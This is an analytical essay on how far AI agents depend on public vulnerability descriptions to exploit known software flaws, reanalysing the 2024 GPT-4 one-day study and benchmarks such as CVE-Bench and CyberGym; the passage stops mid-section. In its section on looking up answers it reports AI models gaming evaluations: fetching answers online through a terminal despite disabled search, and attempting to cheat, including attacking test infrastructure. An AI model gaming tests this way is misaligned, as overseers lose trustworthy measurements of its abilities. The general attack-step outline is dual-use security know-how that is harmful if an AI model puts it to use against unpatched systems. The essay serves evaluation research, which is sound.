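# How much AI agents depend on the vulnerability description when they exploit known software flaws

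## What does a vulnerability description tell an attacker?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend, such as showing private records to a stranger or running a stranger's commands. An exploit is the input, script or series of actions that uses the flaw to do this. Software makers and security researchers publish short descriptions of the vulnerabilities they find so that people who run the software know what to fix, but attackers can read them too.

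Since 2024, researchers have tested what AI agents can do with vulnerability descriptions. An agent here is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a terminal and a web browser. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the output goes back to the model, until the model stops or runs out of budget. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested it on 15 real vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them with the public description and 7% without it. Interpreting that gap requires knowing what such a description contains, which varies a good deal.

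### The public record of a flaw

Most public descriptions come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, or CVE. Each entry has an identifier, such as CVE-2024-4223, and a short text. Authorised organisations write the entries, and often the organisation is the maker of the affected software. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under these rules, in force since August 2024, an entry must identify at least one affected product and the type of flaw, summarise the flaw in prose, and link to at least one public page about it. The text is there so that readers can tell this flaw from similar ones. Attack steps are not among the requirements, and neither is a proof of concept, which is an input or script that shows the flaw is real.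 (Many proofs of concept only crash the program. Someone who wants data or control still has work to do after that.)

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), republishes CVE entries. Its staff add a severity score, a standard label for the type of flaw and a list of affected products, working from public material without testing the flaws themselves. The staff can no longer keep up with the number of entries. Abdullahi reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) that CVE disclosures passed 100,000 in 2026, and since April of that year NIST (2026) has added details only to entries that meet its priority criteria.

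For an attacker, the most useful part of an NVD page may be its list of links. NVD's *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages* warns that the linked material can include details missing from the CVE text. A link might lead to the vendor's advisory, a researcher's write-up, a proof of concept or the patch. So an experimenter who gives an agent "the CVE entry" may be providing only a one-paragraph description, or may also be providing access to the linked material.

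A patch is the code change that removes a flaw. It also shows where the flaw was, since anyone can compare the old lines with the new ones. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, that attackers routinely work backwards from a patch to an attack on systems that have not yet installed it. A vulnerability that is publicly disclosed but still unpatched on the target is called a one-day vulnerability, though it can stay unpatched for much longer than a day.

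Google Threat Intelligence Group reserves "zero-day" for a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Benchmark designers often use the term more loosely, for a known vulnerability that they don't tell the agent about. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) does this with 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. In its zero-day setting, the agent gets the target, a list of acceptable goals and any basic usage instructions it needs. In its one-day setting, the agent also gets the NVD's description of the flaw. Success in the zero-day setting is impressive, but it is not the same as finding a flaw nobody knew about, because the testers picked a target that certainly has an exploitable flaw, and text about that flaw may have been in the model's training data.

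### What the text usually includes

Guo, Xing and Li (2020), in *Predicting Missing Information of Key Aspects in Vulnerability Reports*, checked 120,103 CVE texts from 1999 to 2019 for six facts. The CVE programme suggests sentence templates that cover most of these facts, roughly "[flaw type] in [component and product] allows [attacker] to [impact] via [attack vector]". About 71% of the texts in a hand-checked sample followed one of these templates. One entry with all six facts is CVE-2005-4676, which describes a flaw in Exiv2, a library that reads the information stored inside image files.

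| Fact | In the entry for CVE-2005-4676 | Share of CVE texts that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | Exiv2 before version 0.9 | over 99% |
| Impact | The application crashes | 94% |
| Type of attacker | Remote | 72% |
| Attack vector (how the attack gets in) | Images with crafted metadata | 62% |
| Type of flaw | Buffer overflow (data overruns the memory set aside for it) | 44% |
| Root cause | Strings lack an end marker before a particular function call | 15% |

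The descriptions most often include facts that a person can observe from outside the program. They least often include the root cause, which would lead a reader towards the faulty code, and 42% gave neither a root cause nor a type of flaw. The 99% figure for affected product doesn't show how many descriptions name a file or function, because Guo and colleagues count the component under that heading, and a description that gives only the product and its version still qualifies.

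Han, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*, found no root cause in 59% of CVE texts from 1999 to 2023. They extracted the facts with a language model, while Guo and colleagues used hand-written rules, so the lower figure does not show that descriptions have improved. Most lack a root cause by either count. When Han and colleagues combined the CVE text with entries for the same flaws in IBM's database, a Japanese database and a Chinese one, the share with no root cause fell to 23%, so an attacker who checks other databases can learn a lot that the CVE text leaves out.

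### The steps of an attack

An attack on a single target involves roughly six steps. They mostly have to happen in order, though attackers return to earlier steps and a skilled attacker may do two at once.

1. *Explore the target.* The attacker works out what software is running, what pages or functions it offers and which of them an outsider can reach. A description narrows this step. The product and version tell the attacker whether the target is worth any effort, but not how this particular installation is laid out. That can be most of the labour: in one successful attack by the GPT-4 agent of Fang and colleagues, on a plugin for the website software WordPress, 70 of the 100 actions went on navigating the site, and the agent had the description.

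2. *Choose a type of flaw to look for.* There are dozens of candidates, and each calls for different probes. A description often supplies the answer outright. The prose does so in fewer than half of the older entries, though the current rules require the type somewhere in the record. An attacker can sometimes infer it from the impact too.

3. *Locate the flaw.* The attacker needs the page, input field or function where the mistake sits. Descriptions mostly narrow this step. A good one names a component or an attack vector; a vague one leaves the attacker to search the whole product.

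4. *Confirm it.* The attacker probes the suspected spot and looks for the behaviour the flaw should produce. No description can do this for a specific target, which may have a patch or an unusual configuration. It does change how to interpret a failed probe. Someone who knows that this version has the flaw can suspect the probe and try again, whereas someone without the description cannot tell a bad probe from a sound piece of code.

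5. *Build a working exploit.* Descriptions largely leave this to the attacker. An attack vector is a hint about where the harmful input goes in, but Fang and colleagues point out that many disclosures give no step-by-step instructions, so the attacker has to reconstruct the steps.

6. *Check the effect.* The impact, which nearly every description includes, tells the attacker what success should look like. The attacker still has to verify that it happened.

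From here on, "finding" a vulnerability means working out that it exists, what type it is and where it is (steps 2 to 4). "Exploiting" it means steps 5 and 6. Exploration helps with both, so the boundary between them is not sharp.

### One entry, worked through

CVE-2024-4223 is a flaw in Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin for running online courses. *CVE-2024-4223 (GCVE-0-2024-4223)* (2024), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the public record, which describes the flaw in two sentences. The description names the product and the affected versions, 2.7.0 and earlier. It identifies the mistake as a "missing capability check on multiple functions", meaning that the plugin carries out certain requests without first checking whether the sender has permission to make them. It also says that attackers can add, change or delete data without logging in.

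This description is better than most because it includes the root cause. A reader can skip step 2, because the description gives the type of flaw, and does not need an account on the site. The reader also knows what to look for at step 6. But the description does not name the functions, the page that exposes them or the request that would trigger them. The reader still has to do a narrower version of step 3 and almost all of step 5. The severity score of 9.8 out of 10 does not help with either step, because it measures how urgently the owner should act.

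The record links to a patch and to an advisory from Wordfence, the security company that published the entry. On the day of publication, 16 May 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked the state of exploitation as "none". CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines "none" in *Exploitation* as no evidence of active attacks and no public proof of concept. So as far as CISA knew that day, nobody had published a ready-made attack.

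CVE-2024-4223 is also one of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench. Zhu and colleagues had to exploit the flaw themselves to prove that the task was solvable. They used the published patch to locate the vulnerable page, then wrote a request that got past WordPress's authentication and deleted entries from the database. In the one-day setting, the task description includes the NVD text but not the patch, so they worked from better information than the description gives the agent. Across the benchmark, setting up the application and reproducing the exploit typically took them 5 to 24 person-hours per vulnerability, even though they could consult a published proof of concept when one existed.

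An advisory with a working proof of concept typically shows the page, the request and the response to expect. This completes steps 2 and 3, reduces step 4 to running the script, and leaves only adapting it to the target in step 5. If the proof of concept only crashes the program, most of step 5 remains. A patch provides more than the CVE text but less than a working proof of concept. It shows the location of the flaw and usually the root cause, but the attacker still has to work out how to reach that code from outside and what to send. Advisories without a proof of concept range from a restatement of the CVE text to a full technical account.

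Researchers use the word "description" loosely. In CyberGym, it is a language model's summary of the developers' note accompanying the patch. Wang and colleagues excluded cases where the note did not give enough information, such as the flaw's approximate location and root cause, so an agent in that benchmark starts with facts that many CVE texts lack. Success rates "with the description" may therefore not be comparable across studies.

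### What a score can and cannot separate

Studies in this literature often report pass at 1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt, or pass at 5, the share it solves in at least one of five attempts. Pass at 5 can be far higher. If an agent had a 20% chance on every attempt at every task, and the attempts were independent, pass at 5 would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Pass at 5 may be the more relevant number for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but it overstates the chance of success for one whose first failure will trigger an alarm.

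Many older tests use capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises built to be solvable, where the agent succeeds by recovering a secret string, the "flag". Wang and colleagues call these settings idealised. Knowing that a solution exists is itself a hint. Tests on real software have to define success differently. The CVE-Bench grader checks whether the agent has achieved any one of eight effects, such as changing the database or making the site unresponsive.

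The score usually records only whether the agent completed the last step. An agent that guessed the wrong type of flaw at step 2 and an agent that found the exact page but got the request wrong at step 5 both get zero. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with a description completes each of the six steps 90% of the time, once it has completed the one before. It succeeds in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its attempts. Without the description, overall success would fall to about 6% if step 3 alone dropped to 10%, or if every step dropped to 63%. The two agents would get the same score, but the first would have one weakness, which a better search method or a single leaked detail could fix, while the second would be worse at every step, and no single hint would fix that.

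When success falls after researchers take the description away, which of these steps has failed?

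## What did the 2024 GPT-4 experiment measure?

The experiment Fang and colleagues published in April 2024 gives a partial answer, because they counted how often the agent recognised the flaw as well as how often it exploited it. Their models are long out of date, so the results don't show what agents can do now. But researchers were still quoting the 87% figure in 2026, usually without the other figures that help readers interpret it.

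### Fifteen flaws that the team could reproduce

Fang and colleagues looked for real vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue and in academic papers. They could use only those they could reproduce in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where an attack harms nobody. They excluded closed-source products because their makers usually disclose a flaw only after patching it. They also excluded many open-source flaws because the old software no longer installed properly or the CVE text gave too little detail to reproduce the problem.

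Fourteen flaws from the catalogue remained. The team added ACIDRain, an attack on web shops and similar sites that exploits how they handle simultaneous database requests. ACIDRain has no CVE entry, so its description must have come from elsewhere. Most of the 15 flaws were in web applications, but the set also included flaws in a tool for running software containers and a Python package for astronomers.

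The filtering probably raised the agent's score when it was given the CVE description. The team excluded any flaw it could not reproduce because the description lacked detail, so the remaining descriptions were likely more informative than average.

### A short program, run five times

The agent was 91 lines of code. It consisted of GPT-4, a prompt, a standard agent loop and a set of tools: a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a file editor and web search results. It worked alone and could not hand part of the job to another agent. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) objected that the agent could have used the search results to look up published exploits.

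Much of the one-day study's design came from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which the same team had published two months earlier. That experiment tested similar agents on 15 practice websites. It counted an agent as successful if at least one of five attempts worked (pass at 5), because an attacker only has to succeed once. The one-day study kept this measure and the same ten models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. It added two open-source vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, for comparison.

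The researchers judged by hand whether each attack had worked. Outsiders can't easily check those judgements because the team published neither the code nor the prompts. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), a study of attacks on Linux machines, lists the experiment as not reproducible for this reason. OpenAI had asked the team not to release the prompts publicly, but the team offered to share them on request.

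### With the description

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (86.7%) in at least one of five attempts. Its success rate per attempt was 40%, or 30 of 75 attempts. Even on the 13 flaws it exploited, more than half of its attempts failed (35 of 65).

For an attacker who gets only one try, 40% is therefore the better figure. Fang and colleagues estimated that an average run cost $3.52, which comes to $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate.

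Neither of GPT-4's two failures shows that it could not build the exploit. One was on Iris, a web application for managing security incidents, whose interface relies heavily on JavaScript, and the agent could not find its way around it. The other was on the monitoring tool Hertzbeat. Its description was in Chinese, and the team thought that this might have confused an agent working from English instructions. I don't think that explanation can carry much weight, 

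since Rohlf put the same advisory to GPT-4 and got a detailed account of what it meant.

Every other model scored zero even with the description, and so did both scanners. The open models were much smaller than the leading commercial systems at the time, so this comparison mostly shows that GPT-4 outperformed weak competitors. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) quotes Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, saying that the agent did nothing "an expert human couldn't do".

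GPT-4's training data might have included information about some of these flaws. Fang and colleagues give the model's training cutoff as 6 November 2023 and count 11 of the 15 flaws as newer than that. They seem to have confused the cutoff with the model's launch date. The token prices they report match GPT-4 Turbo, which launched on 6 November, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI DevDay*, but OpenAI gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2023. A later version at the same price has a cutoff of December 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview*, and the study does not specify which version it used. The uncertainty about the cutoff matters little for the 11 newer flaws, because they were all disclosed in 2024.

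### Without the description

The team then ran the GPT-4 agent on the same 15 flaws without their descriptions, and it exploited one (7%). If it again had five attempts per flaw, between 1 and 5 of its 75 attempts succeeded, all on that one flaw.

Without the description, the agent identified the correct vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five. This is the study's most useful result for separating finding a flaw from exploiting it, but people rarely quote it. Dark Reading's article left it out, along with the 7%. *FORGE* (2026), which describes a system for reproducing vulnerabilities, gives only the 87%, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the 87% and the other models' 0%.

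Fang and colleagues also report that the agent identified 55.6% of the flaws disclosed after the training cutoff. That cannot be a share of all 11 such flaws, because five would be 45.5% and six would be 54.5%, but it matches five of nine. With the description, the agent exploited nine of the newer flaws, all but Iris and Hertzbeat. Perhaps the team left those two out of the calculation, but the paper includes no explanation.

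If five is the right numerator, the agent identified five newer flaws and none of the four older ones. That would be evidence against it having remembered published descriptions, but four older flaws are too few to settle whether it did.

### Why the agent missed most of them

Fang and colleagues blame the agent's poor results without the description on the way it searched. Their example is CVE-2024-24524, a flaw in a website management system. An attacker exploits it by tricking a logged-in administrator's browser into sending a request that runs code on the server. Without the description, the agent listed several types of attack that might work, picked one and stayed with it. For instance, it might try several versions of a database attack without trying the other types on its list.

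The length of the runs fits this account. The agent took an average of 24.3 actions with the description and 21.3 without it. If it had tried one type of flaw after another, it should have needed many more actions without the description. The team suspected that the limit on how much text GPT-4 could process at once was partly responsible, and suggested adding subagents to try different attacks. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) later built such a system, described in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*.

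In the team's earlier experiment on practice websites, GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 flaws (73.3%) without being told which flaw to look for. Fang and colleagues saw it abandon a failed attack and try another in several cases, but it didn't do this reliably. On one site, it never tried the right attack unless it started with it. The practice sites were also easier to search, and the agent could consult six documents about web attacks, so the drop from 73.3% to 7% in the later experiment can't be attributed to any single cause.

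Some flaws may also be hard to recognise however well the agent searches. Whether a shop is vulnerable to ACIDRain depends on how its server code groups database operations, which a visitor can't see. With the description, the attacker knows the flaw is there, but still has to place a test order, note what the checkout page sends, and write and run a program that exploits the timing.

### How much of the loss was in finding?

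Suppose that the description did nothing except supply the finding step. Without it, the agent would fail on every flaw that it did not identify, and would do as well as before on the ones that it did. It identified 5 of 15 flaws, and with the description it exploited 13 of 15, so the expected number of exploits is:

15 × (5/15) × (13/15) ≈ 4.3

The agent exploited 13 flaws with the description and one without it, a loss of 12. Under this model, failure to find the flaw accounts for about 8.7 of the lost exploits (13 − 4.3), or 72%. The agent lost the other 3.3, or 28%, after it had identified the flaw.

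This calculation assumes that all the flaws were equally hard and that identifying a flaw was independent of being able to exploit it. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but the answer doesn't depend much on them. The agent failed on only two flaws when it had the description, so it must have exploited at least three of the five that it could also identify without help. Assuming that its single success without the description was also one of the 13 flaws it exploited with it, between 8 and 10 of the 12 lost exploits were on flaws it never identified, or between two thirds and five sixths of the loss.

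A bigger problem is that the meaning of "identified" is unclear. If the agent had to name the type of flaw and its location, then the remaining 28% reflects failures to exploit flaws it had found. If it only had to mention the right type, some of that 28% also reflects failures to find the flaw, because the agent still had to locate and confirm it. On the loosest reading, an agent that listed the right attack at the start and then pursued a different one would count as having identified the flaw. The team's account of the agent's behaviour would then explain the four unexploited flaws as well as the ten unidentified ones.

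The number of tries also matters. With the description, the agent had five chances to exploit each flaw. Without it, the agent may have had only one real chance at some of the flaws it identified, if one correct identification in five attempts was enough to count. A single attempt with the description worked 40% of the time. At that rate, five flaws with one chance each would produce two exploits on average, and one or none about a third of the time. The single exploit would then be unsurprising, and lacking the description may have made the agent little or no worse at exploiting a flaw once it had identified it. The agent's problem would be that it did not find the same flaw often enough to get several tries at it.

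Solving the finding problem would also not necessarily recover the full "three quarters". If the agent had identified all 15 flaws but still exploited only one in five, it would have exploited three, compared with 13 when it had the full description. Unless the one-in-five rate was due to bad luck or fewer tries, the description helped with more than identifying the flaw. It might also have included where to send the harmful input, or what a successful attack would look like.

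### What 15 flaws can establish

All of these shares come from very small counts. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a count, without using approximations meant for large samples.

| Result | Count | Observed share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 exploits the flaw with the description | 13 of 15 | 87% | 60% to 98% |
| GPT-4 exploits the flaw without the description | 1 of 15 | 7% | 0.2% to 32% |
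| GPT-4 identifies the flaw without the description | 5 of 15 | 33% | 12% to 62% |
| GPT-4 exploits a flaw that it identified | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |
| Any one of the other models exploits the flaw with the description | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 22% |

The usual textbook formula for confidence intervals works badly on a test this small. For 1 success in 15 it gives a range from −6% to 19%, and for 0 in 15 it gives a range of zero width, as if the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using it on small tests for these reasons. They consider exact intervals somewhat too wide and prefer the Wilson interval. Using it here makes little practical difference, giving 62% to 96% with the description and 1% to 30% without it.

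The gap between the two conditions is still unlikely to be due to chance. The agent faced the same 15 flaws both times, so the comparison depends on the flaws where its result changed. If its one success without the description was on a flaw it also exploited with the description, then it exploited 12 flaws only with the description and none only without it. If the description made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of all 12 going the same way would be 2 × 0.5¹², or about 0.0005. If the one success was instead on Iris or Hertzbeat, the two flaws the agent failed to exploit with the description, the probability of a split at least as uneven would still be only about 0.002.

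This is an exact version of McNemar's test, which Arawjo (2026) recommends for paired pass-or-fail results in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 cases. The main comparison just meets that minimum, but the result of one success among five identified flaws falls short of it. The interval that Arawjo recommends for a paired difference puts the gap between 43 and 98 percentage points. The description helped GPT-4 a great deal on these flaws, but the data do not show whether it roughly doubles an agent's success or accounts for nearly all of it.

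Five attempts at the same flaw share its website, description and difficulties, so they provide much less information than attempts at five different flaws. Treating the 75 attempts as independent would therefore make the results look more precise than they are. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about clustered test questions.

The evidence is weakest for a separate loss after identification. If GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the flaws it knew about, the chance of it exploiting at most one out of five would be about 1 in 700. But its true rate with the description might be as low as 60%, which would raise that chance to about 9%. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that the agent had fewer tries. Researchers would need roughly 60 to 100 identified flaws to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share that an agent goes on to exploit. If the agent identifies one in three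 flaws, they would have to test roughly 200 to 300.

Scoring by hand adds some uncertainty that confidence intervals don't include. With the description, what counts as success is fairly clear because the agent is trying to exploit the same flaw the judge is checking for. Without it, the agent might break into the software another way. In the later multi-agent tests, for example, one run planted a script on a page through a flaw other than the one in the CVE entry. The software's owner would consider that a successful attack, but a judge checking for a specific CVE would mark it as a failure. If the 2024 agent ever did this, the 7% success rate understates how often it broke into the software, though it would still fairly measure how often it found the listed flaw.

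A few such cases would not overturn the main result. Suppose the judges had wrongly failed the agent on three flaws without the description, and it had exploited all three with the description. It would then have four successes without the description instead of one, and nine flaws would still have gone from success to failure when the description was removed, with none going the other way. The probability of a split that uneven by chance is about 0.004. The estimate of how much of the loss came from failing to find the flaw would be much less stable, since it depends on how the same few flaws are classified.

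### Which flaws the result applies to

The intervals in the table are calculated as if the 15 flaws were a random sample from a larger group, but Fang and colleagues chose flaws that they could reproduce. Flaws that researchers can reproduce from public information are likely to be easier for an agent to reproduce too. The range of 60% to 98% therefore applies at best to flaws like these, which are in open-source software, mostly on the web, and have descriptions clear enough for the researchers to work from.

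The flaws also varied in difficulty. Dark Reading counted eight of the 15 as high or critical in severity, but severity is a poor guide to how hard an exploit is to write. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws and judged them all very simple, most of them only a few lines long. One required little more than requesting a web address and reading a secret key out of the reply. Nearly all the difficulty of an exploit like that is in knowing where to look, so the agent's success rate would very likely collapse without the description. The same agent could show a much smaller gap between its results with and without descriptions on a set of flaws that are easy to find but laborious to exploit.

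Agents have done far worse on other flaws, even with the description. *FORGE* reports that the best agent in the one-day setting exploited 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical web flaws assembled by Zhu and colleagues. If that means 5 of the 40, the exact interval runs from about 4% to 27%, well below the 2024 experiment's lower bound of 60%. Chance can't account for the difference. CVE-Bench used different flaws, different agents and an automatic grader that accepts only certain effects, and the comparison does not show which of these mattered most. It does show that 87% was not a general rate at which agents could turn descriptions into working attacks.

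## What else changed when the description was removed?

The 2024 experiment attributes the whole difference between 87% and 7% to the description, but removing it may have changed other things too. An agent that knows a CVE number can look it up, and may also remember details about it from training. An agent without the description might also exploit a different flaw, and whether that counts as a success depends on what the judges accept.

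### Looking up the answer

The 2024 agent could search the web, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. The NVD entries linked to all of these exploits, and the NVD link was often the first result on Google. So the description may have helped GPT-4 by telling it what to search for. If so, the gap between its results with and without the description would still be real, but it would mostly reflect the value of knowing what to look up.

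Rohlf tried to test this by giving GPT-4 a CVE description and no way to search. It failed because the description left out a specific file descriptor (the number a program uses to refer to an open file), which the public exploits included. He doesn't make clear which CVE he tested. The surrounding passage is about a Python package, but the missing detail fits a flaw in runc, a tool for running software containers.

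If the flaw was runc, the result is informative, because Fang and colleagues' agent did exploit it. The flaw became public in January 2024, after the model's training data ended, so the agent probably didn't get the missing detail from memory. It more likely found the detail by searching or experimenting. Rohlf doesn't mention giving GPT-4 a terminal or a target to experiment on, and an agent with both might have worked the detail out. One failed attempt at one flaw isn't enough to tell whether the detail came from search or experiment.

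The number of actions per run gives mixed, indirect evidence about whether the agent found exploits online. GPT-4 averaged 10.6 actions on runc, the fewest for any of the 15 flaws. A quick look-up could explain this, but Rohlf describes the exploit as a simple command line, so it might have been quick anyway. On the ticket-reservation system alf.io, where Rohlf thought a single web request was enough, the agent averaged 35.2 actions. An agent that had found that exploit online should have needed far fewer, but the average may include failed runs.

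Copying the exploits that Rohlf found also can't explain every success. He found none for four of the flaws, and GPT-4 failed on only two of the 15, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. (Other exploits may have existed that he did not find.)

The agent may have seen more than the catalogue text. Rohlf says that the Chinese text that may have confused it on Hertzbeat is the advisory, and that the advisory contains a proof of concept. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* also reported that GPT-4 needed further information from links in the CVE description. If the agent had the Hertzbeat advisory, it failed despite having a proof of concept, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it succeeded elsewhere just by copying.

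The agent's logs would resolve most of this uncertainty, because they would show whether it searched, which pages it opened and whether its attacks resembled published ones. The prompts would show only what the agent was told to do. It is also unclear whether the agent kept its search tool in the runs without the description. If it did, it might have identified some of the five flaws by searching for known flaws in the product it saw on the screen. Rohlf adds that the team did not say whether the agent could read the vulnerable program's code.

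A cleaner experiment would have four conditions: with and without the description, each with and without web access. The 2024 study ran at most two of them. The most important missing condition is the description without web access, and Rohlf's single test is the only result for it on these flaws.

Real attackers can search the web, so an agent that finds and adapts a public exploit is a realistic threat to anyone who hasn't installed the patch. But a test with web access can't show whether GPT-4 could build an exploit from the description alone, because the model may have found one online.

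Later researchers tried to prevent agents from looking up the vulnerabilities. In their study of agent teams, Zhu and colleagues checked by hand that the agents did not search for them. They describe this check for the specialised agents in the team, and it is less clear that it covered the single agent with the description that they used for comparison. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, turned off the web search and web fetch tools for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Given a description and the source code, the model still passed 85.3% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. Passing a task only requires crashing the program, which is easier than most of what the 2024 agent had to do, but the result shows that a 2026 model can get a lot out of a description without a search tool.

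Turning off search tools may not stop an agent from looking up answers, because an agent with a terminal can fetch web pages through it. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes this happening in tests at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 found answers online in three runs and its o3 model did so in one. These cases made up only 0.3% of the Cybench logs, which CAISI treats as a lower bound, but both models were among the newer and more capable ones tested.

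The UK AI Security Institute found more frequent attempts to cheat in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These rates also include attacks on the test infrastructure and guessed answers, so the rate for look-ups alone must be lower. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

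### Remembering the answer

Blocking web access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Its training data may contain a CVE number alongside the advisory, a researcher's write-up and a working exploit, and the number or the description could be enough for the model to recall them. A model that sees only the target has a weaker cue. Memory could therefore raise the score with the description more than the score without it, making the description look more useful than it would be for a new flaw. Memory could also make the description look less useful, if a model recognises an old version of a program and remembers what was wrong with it.

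Fang and colleagues answered this concern by pointing to the newer flaws. GPT-4 exploited 9 of those 11 and all four older ones. If the two failures fell at random among the 15 flaws, both would involve newer flaws 52% of the time. The result is consistent with GPT-4 getting no help from memory, but 15 flaws are too few to detect a moderate effect.

Wang and colleagues had enough tasks for a better test. They split CyberGym's flaws into those disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, then compared success rates on the two groups when the models were given the description. They did this for the four models that had more than 50 flaws in the later group.

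| Model | Disclosed before cutoff | Disclosed after cutoff | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the later flaws, which they could not have read about. This is good evidence that these three did not succeed mainly by reciting published answers. If they had, their scores on the later flaws should have fallen sharply.

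The comparison between older and newer flaws is much weaker evidence against a modest effect of memory. For GPT-4.1, a 95% interval for the difference (calculated from Wilson intervals) runs from about 1 percentage point in favour of the newer flaws to 7 points in favour of the older ones. GPT-4.1 scored only 9.7% on the older flaws, so memory could account for most of that score or none of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation is consistent with an advantage of up to 5 points on the older flaws.

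The comparison also assumes that older and newer flaws are equally hard, and there is some reason to doubt that. CyberGym takes 1,368 flaws from an existing dataset that ends in July 2024, and Wang and colleagues collected the other 139 later. GPT-4.1's 142 post-cutoff flaws must be almost the same set as those 139. When Ding and Wu ran GLM-5.3, it passed 92.1% of the 139 tasks and 84.6% of the others, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. If the newer tasks are easier, the similar scores in the table could hide a small benefit from memory, and GPT-4.1's drop would understate the real one. (GLM-5.3 may also just remember the newer flaws better.)

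The main question here is whether memory changes the gap between the two conditions. Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough check for GPT-4.1. Without the description, it reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and the same share of the newer ones (5 of 142), so there is no sign that memory helped it find flaws unaided. With the description, its success rate was 2.8 times as high on the older flaws but only 1.6 times as high on the newer ones (8 against 5). This would fit with descriptions working partly by helping the model remember the flaws, but with counts of eight and five, the difference could easily be chance. The CyberGym paper doesn't give figures for the same comparison for any other model.

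CyberGym may also be a poor test for this effect. Its descriptions are rewritten developers' notes, which are probably weaker reminders than a CVE number that appears on hundreds of web pages. The latest flaw in the set was disclosed in April 2025, so models trained in 2026 have probably had the chance to read about all of them, which leaves no group of unseen flaws to compare with GLM-5.3's 85.3%. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests the separate stages of an attack, should stay useful for longer because it includes 83 flaws that are undisclosed or have no CVE entry, alongside 208 public CVEs.

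More recent work has tested memory in other ways:

- *RustMizan* (2026) reports a deliberate leak. The researchers trained three open models on the benchmark's own data, going through it ten times, and all three got higher scores for detecting flaws. This proves that leaked answers can inflate a score, but ten passes over the exact test is a far heavier dose than a model would get from ordinary web pages.
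- For *Sifting the Noise* (2026), researchers gave three models nothing but the name of a test case and asked whether the code was vulnerable. The models were right 49.8% to 51.6% of the time, which is what guessing would give. The names were serial numbers from a practice benchmark, though, and much less has been written about those than about a CVE.
- In *AgentXploit* (2026), the researchers stripped names, comments and file paths out of the code while keeping the flaw. They also required a working attack on a running system, so reciting a CVE description was not enough. They still concluded that remembered attack strategies might have helped.
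- Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning* (2026) found that training recall was the most common confirmed form of cheating on the company's benchmark for secure coding. Endor Labs sells security software, and writing a fix is a different task from attacking, but public fixes and public exploits can get into training data in the same way.

The 2024 experiment calls for a follow-up test that gives a model only the CVE number, with no description or web access, and measures how much of the exploit it can produce. None of these tests does quite that. Running it on flaws from before and after the cutoff would show how much of the description's value comes from the number.

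### Breaking in another way

An agent without the description looks for any way in, and old software often has several. The measured gap between agents with and without the description is therefore wider when judges accept only the listed flaw than when they accept any successful attack.

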